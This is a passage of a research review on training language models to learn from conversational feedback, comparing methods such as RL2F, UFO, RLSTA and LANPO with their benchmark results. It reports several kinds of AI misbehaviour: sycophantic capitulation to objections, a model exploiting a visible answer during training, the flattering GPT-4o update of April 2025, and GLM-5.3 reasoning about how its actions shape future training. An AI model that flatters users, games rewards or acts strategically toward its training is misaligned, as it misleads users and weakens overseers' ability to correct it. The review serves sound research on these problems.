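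With lessons alone, the model was slow to learn to ask questions, so Cook and colleagues added an earlier SFT stage called Q-priming. They replaced some of the student's wrong answers in the training dialogues with questions, more often early in the conversation than late. To make the questions useful, they let the model see the solution while writing them. After Q-priming and reinforcement learning, the model was more than five times as likely as the original to ask a clarifying question in the split-up problems, and it made far fewer premature attempts. The model also did better in mathematics with Q-priming than with an SFT stage without added questions.

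### Comments from a program

*Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson, 2025) treats the use of feedback as a general skill that training can improve. In its method, CORGI, a program scores each of the model's attempts and reports which requirements the attempt violates. For example, the model might have to complete a sentence in exactly four words, the last of which is "first". CORGI doesn't need a teacher model or reference answers.

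The reward for a session is the highest score of any attempt, because a user could keep the best version. The comparison model trained on the same scores but made only one attempt per task and never saw the comments. At test time, all models received the same comments and had 10 attempts (Llama 2) or 20 (Llama 3). The table shows how often they met every requirement.

| Model | Tasks | Original | Single-attempt training | CORGI |
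|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Used in training | 68.8% | 70.7% | 74.6% |
| | New | 55.4% | 52.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Used in training | 86.3% | 87.3% | 90.8% |
| | New | 84.2% | 84.0% | 85.2% |

The new tasks included forming a word from given letters and dividing students into groups according to whom they wanted to work with. CORGI scored 3.1 and 1.0 points higher than the original models on these tasks, so the skill transferred modestly, while single-attempt training didn't transfer at all.

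Bezalel and colleagues then varied the training design for Llama 2 on one task. Allowing only one round of feedback during training made the model considerably worse, and rewarding the last attempt instead of the best one also hurt. Replacing the detailed comments with "Your output is incorrect. Please try again." greatly lowered performance, but the model trained on this message still used it better than the original model did.

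### Comments only when every attempt fails

Comments can also help a model learn from problems that are too hard for ordinary reinforcement learning. GRPO compares each attempt's reward $r_k$ with the rest of its group, using the group's mean and standard deviation:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of eight attempts is right, its value $A_k$ is 2.65, and each wrong attempt gets −0.38. The update makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

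*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses comments only in this last case. GPT-4o summarizes what went wrong across the eight attempts and suggests how to fix it. The software inserts this comment into the model's reasoning, and the model makes eight new attempts. There can be up to two such rounds. If only some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO proceeds as usual. If all of them succeed, there is again no contrast within the group, so the model is instead trained to prefer the new answers to the old failures, using a method similar to DPO.

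The main aim is to train a model that solves more problems unaided. Across eight mathematics and science tests without feedback, Qwen3-4B averaged 50.3% before training, 61.2% after GRPO and 68.4% after MulFeRL. The quality of the comments used in training mattered. When a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote them, the average was 61.3%, about the same as GRPO without comments. When the original Qwen3-4B commented on its own work, the average was 65.6%.

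Li and colleagues also gave the trained models comments at test time, on a set of questions about mathematical and scientific theorems. MulFeRL scored highest however many comments the models received, but it already led GRPO by about 6 points without any, so this doesn't establish that it used comments better. During training, the model receives only the problem and the comment, not its failed answers. That should reduce repetition, but the model gets no practice revising an answer that remains in the conversation, as a chatbot must.

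### Reliance on earlier answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address that problem in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. They define contextual inertia as a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning even after the user has supplied new information or a correction. They collected failed conversations about problems that the model could usually solve when it received all the information at once. They then had GPT-4o identify the cause of each failure, and it attributed between 70% and 90% of the failures to the model's earlier replies rather than to a new mistake in the last one.

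The final reply resembled the previous one about equally often in successful and failed conversations, so the models relied on their earlier work whether or not it was good.

The researchers' remedy, RLSTA, uses the model's ability to solve complete problems as a guide. It selects conversations in which the model does worse than it would if it received all the information in one message, $x_{\text{full}}$. It then rewards the final reply for being correct and adds a smaller reward for resembling what the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, would write in response to that message:

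$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{full}},\, y_{<t})\right)^{1/n}$$

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the reply's $n$ tokens. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is 0.71. A reply that still uses an outdated number would score lower because it would be unlikely given the complete, corrected problem.

In one test, the user states a mathematics problem with some wrong numbers, then corrects them one at a time. The table shows accuracy after four kinds of training on multi-turn conversations.

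| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | GRPO | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.3% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9% | 69.4% | 52.2% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.4% | 80.9% | 80.1% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.5% | 51.9% | 36.8% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct final answers in multi-turn conversations, which plain GRPO also does. The extra reward helped more when information arrived gradually, raising accuracy in mathematics by another 4 to 8 points.

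The DPO results are evidence against the idea that preference optimization teaches models to use corrections. The training pairs contrasted a correct reply with the model's own wrong reply to the same conversation, yet DPO made all four models worse at handling corrections. This may be partly because the preferred replies differed in style from what the model would naturally say in the middle of a conversation, since it had written them in response to a complete problem.

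Chen and colleagues also compared RLSTA with CollabLLM, which rewards replies that improve the rest of the conversation. Both methods started from Llama 3.1 8B. When a simulated user revealed mathematics problems gradually, the original model solved 44.3% of them, the CollabLLM model 43.3% and the RLSTA model 65.4%. This is consistent with CollabLLM's user study, which suggested that a model can learn to invite feedback without learning to use it.

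### The dispute over "try again"

If informative comments help, it is less clear whether training with a bare "try again" does. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who found that single-turn reinforcement learning makes models repeat wrong answers, proposed the simplest possible remedy. Their method, UFO, adds "try again" after each wrong answer during training and rewards eventual success. It reduces the reward for later successes and subtracts a penalty for repetition:

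$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of attempts, $E$ is the number of different answers among them, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is $0.8\lambda$ if a model gives the same answer five times and zero if it gives five different answers.

Over five attempts, UFO did better than single-turn training in 39 of 45 combinations of model and test set, and worse in two. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5 3B on MMLU, where success rose from 66.8% to 85.2%. During training, the share of new answers rose from 80% to more than 90%.

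Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, came to the opposite conclusion with the same model, Qwen2.5 3B. They told it when an answer was wrong and asked it to reflect and try again. They tried reinforcing every reply in a successful conversation, reinforcing only the last one, and reinforcing every reply but giving less reward for later success. None of these strategies had a clear advantage over single-turn training when the models could retry with feedback, and models trained with any of the three did worse on independent attempts.

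| | Found a clear gain | Found little gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | Varied mathematics problems based on the MATH set | Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) |
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO |
| Reward for later success | Lower | Full in two strategies, lower in one |
| Penalty for repetition | Yes | No |
| Attempts at test time | 5 | 8 |

Liu, Song and colleagues object that UFO's main comparison is unfair. The UFO model made five attempts in a row and could see its rejected answers, while the single-turn model made five independent attempts without seeing what it had already tried. The criticism is reasonable, but this difference doesn't explain the whole gain. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested the single-turn model with "try again" messages, and UFO still had a relative advantage of more than 6%.

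The choice of problems probably explains much of the disagreement. In UFO's results for Qwen2.5 3B, single-turn training reached 93.0% on GSM8K within five attempts, and UFO raised this only to 95.3%. On TheoremQA, a much harder set, UFO raised the success rate from 32.0% to 40.8%. An experiment limited to GSM8K would therefore miss most of the benefit.

The temperature setting used in testing may explain why multi-turn training seemed to do harm. Liu, Song and colleagues set it to 0, so the model always chose its most probable token. Eight independent attempts would then be practically identical, and the result would measure little more than how often the first answer was right. Training that gives the full reward for success on the eighth attempt does little to encourage a correct first answer. Consistent with this, the drop was smallest when later success was rewarded less.

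The reward schedule is less likely to explain why only UFO improved results with retries, since Liu, Wang and colleagues found similar success rates with constant and decreasing rewards. The repetition penalty might explain the difference, but neither group tested the penalty in the other's setup.

The disagreement also concerns only feedback that contains almost no information. Liu, Song and colleagues argue that a model can restart a mathematics problem because its failed attempt contributes little to the solution. They expect multi-turn training to matter more when each turn adds something necessary. The teacher's comments in RL2F and the missing pieces in split-up problems do that, so the two sets of results are compatible.

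### Beyond checkable answers and simulated teachers

Nearly all these methods depend on a program that checks whether the final answer is right. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that more subjective tasks would need subtler reward models, which could bring back the weaknesses of learned rewards. One alternative is to train models on mathematics and have them apply what they learn to other tasks, but this transfer has been weak for the skills that matter most in chat. RL2F raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for finding out a user's preferences from 29.3% to 32.5%, and for recommending films from 69.3% to 69.6%.

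RLSTA offers another way, because its second reward compares a reply with the model's own behaviour and needs no reference answer. Chen and colleagues found that this reward alone worked about as well as the full method. However, the step that selects the training conversations, as they define it, still checks answers, so the approach still needs reference answers. It also can't teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve with complete information.

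The teachers and users in these experiments are programs or language models. A person, by contrast, may give a vague comment, notice only one of several mistakes or lose patience after the second attempt. The finding that a student can learn from a teacher no stronger than itself is encouraging, since such a teacher will sometimes explain an error badly. But the teachers in these experiments are always right that there is an error.

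### Teachers that are always right

In RL2F, the teacher comments only after the program has rejected an answer, so the student never receives an objection to a correct answer and can never earn a reward by keeping its answer after a comment. If a user objects only to wrong answers, the Bayesian formula used earlier gives zero probability that an answer was right after an objection, however confident the model was. A student could therefore learn to treat any objection as proof that it is wrong, and it would then capitulate when real users object to correct answers.

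Klissarov and colleagues ask whether the mechanism that makes a model more adaptable could also encourage sycophancy. They call for further study, but they didn't test the model with false comments. Tayal and colleagues also worry that SFT on examples that include a critique and the revised answer could teach a model to follow critiques whether or not they are correct.

One reply is that RL2F rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the teacher. The teacher gives reasons, and a student that checks them will do better than one that simply changes its answer. In one of the published conversations, the trained model at first treats its equation as correct, then works through it again on a different scale before accepting the teacher's objection. If it had learned to check comments in this way, it might also notice a false one. But the teacher was right in that conversation, so a model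 that accepted comments without checking them could have reached the same answer.

Training with an always-correct teacher could reward a model for changing its answer whenever it is told it is wrong, and evidence from other models suggests that this danger is real. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that received feedback unrelated to whether its answers were right. The model treated a message saying it was wrong as an instruction to change its answer, dropping 22% to 32% of its right answers and correcting only about 6% of its wrong ones. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, this message lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points at the first training stage and by about 9 at the last, after preference optimization.

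*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that a model's sycophancy is hard to separate internally from its response to good corrections. An intervention that greatly reduced sycophancy also made the model less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. If the two behaviours share a mechanism, training a model to respond more to good corrections might also make it respond more to bad ones, although the experiment only tested weakening these responses.

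*Interactive Episodic Memory with User Feedback* (2026) directly tests how a system that finds moments in long videos responds to deliberately wrong feedback. The researchers trained the system only on correct feedback, then gave it a hint pointing to the wrong part of the video. It found the right moment less than 1% of the time after the false hint, but 22.6% of the time after three further, correct hints, about as often as without the false one. The researchers wrote their feedback for searches that the system had initially got wrong, so the result is little evidence of whether a false hint would make it abandon a correct answer.

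The closest evidence for language models comes from training on persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only to accept good arguments generally became better at accepting them but worse at resisting bad ones. Models trained only to resist bad arguments lost their ability to accept good ones. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. It also allowed a strong and a weak model discussing a question to do well regardless of which spoke first, whereas the accuracy of pairs without this training depended on the order.

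These results support the objection to always-correct teachers, since the accept-only training resembles RL2F's lessons. They also suggest a remedy in which some lessons could continue after a correct answer, with the teacher arguing against it, and the student earns a reward only if its final answer is still right.

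## Turning feedback from conversations into further training

A chatbot told that it has the wrong year for a treaty may fix its answer, but the next person to ask will probably get the wrong year again. RL2F and similar methods train a model to use such corrections better. Developers can also use the corrections themselves to change the model's weights, so that nobody has to repeat them.

### Training the first attempt on the second

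Models often solve a problem on the second attempt, after reading a comment on the first. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use the second attempt to improve the first:

1. The model gives an answer $y_0$ to a prompt $x_0$.
2. A second model comments on the answer.
3. The first model reads the prompt, its answer and the comment, and writes a revised answer $y_1$.
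4. If $y_1$ is good, training makes it more likely as a reply to $x_0$ alone, as if the model had never needed the comment.

The researchers call this self distillation, because the model that has seen the comment acts as teacher to the same model without it. Each revised answer pushes the weights in the direction

$$\big(R(y_1) - \bar{R}_0\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts at the same problem, and $\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)$ is the change in the weights that makes the revised answer more likely when the prompt doesn't include the comment.

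Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts at a problem right, then reads the comments and gets all eight right. GRPO would compare the revised answers only with each other. Their rewards are all equal, so the model would learn nothing from them, even though the comments worked perfectly. Using the first attempts' average reward, $\bar{R}_0 = 0.25$, as the baseline instead gives each revised answer an advantage of 0.75.

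The formula is also an approximation. The model wrote $y_1$ with the comment in view, so an exact method would weight each answer by how much less likely it would have been without the comment. That weight is a product over every token in the answer and can vary widely. Song and colleagues left it out, which biases the training somewhat but made it more stable and improved the results.

Their second method trains the model to predict the comments, as a variant of RL2F does. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B solved a problem on its first attempt, with no feedback at test time.

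| Task | Before training | Single-turn GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO | Self distillation | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, after training on the DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

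Multi-turn GRPO used the same kind of comments in training, but on three of the four tasks its first attempts were no better than those of single-turn GRPO. Evidently, training a model to use comments doesn't always improve the answers it gives before receiving any. The new methods did far better on the puzzles, but their advantage in mathematics was only 2 to 4 points.

The comments came from a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the student, so some of the gain probably came from the stronger model's knowledge. The content of the comments also mattered, because self distillation worked much less well when the researchers replaced them with a statement of whether the answer was correct.

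### Asking for a favourable review

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces a comment such as "correct, but too long" to a single number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train on the comment itself. They collect replies with a comment on each, put the comment before the prompt, and train the model to write the reply that received it. The model thus learns which kinds of reply receive which comments. To get a good answer later, the user puts a favourable comment before the prompt.

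If $c$ is the comment, the ideal result of this training, which they call a feedback-conditional policy, is

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and a reviewer writes "correct and clear" about 80% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Given that comment in advance, the ideal policy answers correctly with probability 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. The same policy maximizes the RLHF objective if $\beta$ is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the comment's probability.

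In a second stage, the model receives new prompts together with favourable comments and writes answers, and a reviewer then comments on each answer. The model trains on these answers paired with the reviewer's comments, so a bad answer becomes an example of what gets a bad review.

Luo and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. GRPO's rewards were GPT-5-nano's numerical scores, so the experiment compared written comments with scores from the same reviewer. It doesn't show that comments can match the exact answer checks developers usually use in mathematics. The first stage also relied on known answers, since the researchers chose one right and one wrong reply to each problem.

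The trained model followed the comments closely. It solved 68.5% of MATH500 problems when given a favourable comment and 17.1% when given one that called the answer incoherent and incomplete. The ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model scored about 76% to 78% whichever comment it received.

This differs from responding to a complaint in conversation. The trained model treats the comment as a description of the answer it should write, whereas a user who calls an answer incoherent wants a coherent one. Luo and colleagues wrap the comment in special markers, which should help the model distinguish such descriptions from complaints, but they leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

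Their method also made training unstable when the favourable comments praised concise answers. The model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for concision, and shortened them again. The researchers fixed this by removing comments about length.

Real users write less carefully than professional reviewers. When GPT-5-nano imitated casual users instead, average accuracy fell from 35.3% to 32.8%, still 5.8 points above the untrained model.

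### When useful feedback fails in training

In *LANPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5 7B, without further training, solved more AIME 2024 problems when it could correct its wrong attempts or when it saw solved examples from another set. The researchers expected similar feedback to speed up reinforcement learning, but it didn't.

They first showed the model the correct answer to the problem it was working on. Accuracy on the training problems rose sharply, but test accuracy was no better than with GRPO, because the model had learned to exploit the answer it was shown. They then showed it correct solutions to other problems. The model often ignored these and answered directly, and again did no better than with GRPO.

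Both failures make sense because the reward goes to any attempt that ends in the right answer, whether or not the model learned from the feedback. The model can earn it by copying a visible answer, or by solving the problem while ignoring an unhelpful example.

LANPO changes the feedback to prevent these shortcuts. When the feedback comes from an earlier attempt at the same problem, the model reviews that attempt without being told whether it was right. When it comes from other problems, the software retrieves only similar ones, reduces their solutions to general principles and common mistakes, and prompts the model to analyse these before attempting the new problem. Some attempts still begin without feedback. A short SFT stage beforehand teaches the model to write and use the summaries.

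On average across four mathematics tests, 7-billion-parameter models trained with LANPO scored 1.3 to 1.9 points higher on their first attempts than one trained with GRPO. With 14 billion parameters, the gain was 0.6 to 2.6 points. These gains are modest for a complicated method, and using both kinds of feedback was no better than using one. The larger LANPO model improved from 64.0% to 67.8% when it could review its work at test time, but Li and colleagues didn't report how much the GRPO model would have gained from the same review.

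The rule against revealing whether an earlier attempt was right may also give a model trained with LANPO some reason to check an answer before changing it. In RL2F's lessons, a comment always means that the answer was wrong, but a model trained with LANPO can't assume this.

### Learning from real users

All these methods use comments from models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* presents two methods that use comments from people, which it calls *Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction*. In the WildChat conversations, users tried again with some feedback or added detail in 26.5% of their messages and expressed approval in only 1.3%.

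In the first method, a model reads the user's follow-up message and rewrites its unsatisfactory answer. DPO then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The second method also works for requests without a follow-up. A model summarizes what a user seems to like, based on the user's past conversations, and a reward model uses this summary to rank 64 possible answers.

Jin, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and had OpenAI's o3 compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The most informative comparison is with a kind of retry baseline, a model trained on rewrites made without the earlier answer or the user's message.

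| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's message | 52.0% | 35.2% |

The users' messages added about 6 points on requests from WildChat and almost nothing on AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction following. Most of the improvement came from training on rewrites of any kind.

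The experiment may understate what users contributed, because the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training conversations with new ones from Llama. As in HelpSteer3-Preference, a complaint could therefore refer to a mistake that the new answer didn't contain.

Filtering made a much larger difference. It raised the guided rewrites' gains from 2.5 to 23.4 points on the WildChat test and from 3.3 to 17.7 on the standard ones. The filter used reward models to discard poor prompts and any rewrite that scored below the original.

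The researchers had no real conversations about difficult reasoning problems, so they simulated users who pointed to a faulty step in a mathematical solution without correcting it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. They did not compare this result with training on rewrites from scratch, so some of the gain may not come from the comments.

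### Is the feedback too noisy?

Liu and colleagues, whose experiments with complaints from LMSYS-Chat-1M are described earlier, are more sceptical. They tested whether using the content of a complaint helps more than using only the fact that the user complained. It did on MT-Bench, a set of short, human-written test questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. In their earlier comparison, a reward model rarely chose the feedback-based rewrite unless its input included the complaint.

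In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend reply that the judges are at fault. In their experiments, the share of flaws that models fixed was 9 to 35 percentage points higher with feedback. But when they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two rewrites was better, it often chose the one made without feedback. On the synthetic examples, it chose the large model's rewrite with feedback 27% of the time and the one without feedback 38% of the time, and the rest were ties.

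That could be reasonable if both rewrites had fixed the flaw, so the researchers looked only at cases where the feedback-based rewrite had fixed it and the other hadn't. The table shows how often the judge chose the corrected answer in these cases. The large model was Gemini 3 Flash and the small one was Qwen3-8B.

| Examples | Model | Judge chose the only corrected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Large | 54.6% |
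| Synthetic | Small | 80.9% |
| Natural | Large | 34% |
| Natural | Small | 54% |

The remaining cases include ties, so the judge didn't always prefer the flawed answer. Still, it is unreliable for checking whether a correction worked. When the researchers showed it an original answer beside a copy with one error inserted, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. But two rewrites differ in many other ways, such as tone and formatting, which can distract from the flaw.

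Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that models struggle to judge corrections they couldn't make themselves. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash chose between two rewrites by Qwen, only one of which was right. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the flaw unaided, but 72.2% when it would have needed feedback. If this holds generally, automated judges will be least reliable where models most need feedback.

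The results also depend on how detailed the feedback is. On a smaller set of examples, Qwen fixed 49% of flaws without feedback, 60% when told that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it.

The evidence from real users is weaker. For natural examples, Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted a flaw as fixed if a judge model found that the rewrite addressed the user's feedback. This criterion favours rewrites produced with access to that feedback, and would count giving in to a mistaken user as a success. Human checks agreed well with the judge on synthetic examples (Cohen's kappa 0.81) but poorly on natural ones (0.24). About half of the natural feedback was excluded from the test because a model judged that it shouldn't apply to everyone, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan.

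The reply also involves no training. It shows that complaints contain useful information and that a common way of measuring their value is unreliable. It is still unclear whether a model trained on complaints would do better on long, complex questions, and a test that uses another model as judge could be subject to the same bias. The filter that helped Jin and colleagues so much might also have discarded some good corrections.

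### Thanks for a failure

A wrong lesson can do more damage when a model learns continuously, because it affects the attempts the model learns from next. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this with small versions of Qwen3. The model carried out 30 tasks a day, mostly in a simulated online shop, and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study had 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

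When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score in the shop rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score reached 55 after a week but had fallen to 27 after two. Letting it also read the user's reaction didn't prevent the decline. In year-long runs, that version peaked at about 52 and finished at 5.

Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge attempts only from the user's reaction. This worked for blunt simulated users but not for polite ones. In one case the model bought nothing, the user warmly thanked it for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt the highest score. Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night, and each of those had trained on one to three such failures.

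A better judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of five runs came close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks, scoring 53 to 60, while the fifth collapsed after a single bad lesson. The four good runs then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although their lessons remained clean. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few lessons.

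The judge can't recover information that the user never had. In a customer service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had really changed their booking or order. The judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, final scores tended to be lower when a higher share of the lessons were failures (rank correlation −0.81). These experiments used very small models and simulated users, so the exact rates are a poor guide to large chatbots. The model also learned only a narrow skill. Training with true outcomes raised the share of test tasks in which it completed a purchase from 19% to 99%, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. The collapsed models had mostly stopped buying anything.

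### Why people give little useful feedback

Real users face similar limits. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that found feedback in fewer than 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations, and much of it was as vague as "wrong". The amount of usable feedback depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Jin and colleagues' higher figure, 26.5% of messages, also includes users who merely refine a request or add detail.

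Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to giving feedback. Users and chatbots may not understand each other (common ground), and users may struggle to check a response (verifiability), put a criticism into words (communication) or give enough detail (informativeness). Kongsilp's customers had the verifiability problem, since people need to be able to check a response before they can usefully correct it.

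The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, an interface with six aids that address these barriers, and compared it with ChatGPT in a study of 20 people. Participants gave better feedback, and gave it more often, with the aids. This suggests that some of the noise comes from the interface and not from users' inability to explain what they want. The study is small and doesn't test whether a model trained on the better feedback would improve more.

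### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Rating a response thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes less effort than writing a comment and gives developers far more data. These ratings also played a part in the best-known failure of training on user feedback, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

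The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought the clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also worsened sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

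A useful signal can have this effect if it is given too much weight. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1 point more than a flattering one, while the click-based reward gives the flattering reply 2 points more. With a weight of 0.9 on the main reward and 0.1 on the click-based reward, the honest reply leads by 0.7 points. If only the weights change, to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points.

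OpenAI released the model after its standard evaluations looked good and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test among its release checks and gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault that training on such clicks might have caused.

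The release began on April 24 and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

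OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the click-based reward, so we don't know how much that reward contributed to the problem. The episode does show why filtering out noise isn't enough. A user who clicks thumbs-up on flattery may be sincere, and a system that correctly interprets the click as approval will still learn to flatter.

### Models that reason about their own training

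Models that consider what training will do to them are a further complication. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, that its current actions could become more likely in future versions, and factors this into its decisions. It did so even in tests that didn't mention training. The goals it was protecting seemed to be ones it believed its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way. Their best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

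None of the published examples involves a user's correction, but the finding matters for measuring responsiveness in training conversations. A model might accept a correction because the correction is right, or because the model expects training to reinforce whatever it does next. Comparing that reply with its reply to a neutral message wouldn't show which reason applies, since the model could believe it was in training both times. Researchers would also need to test the model when it expects no training update, which is hard to arrange. OpenAI found that after extensive reinforcement learning, it was sometimes difficult to tell whether a model thought it was in training.
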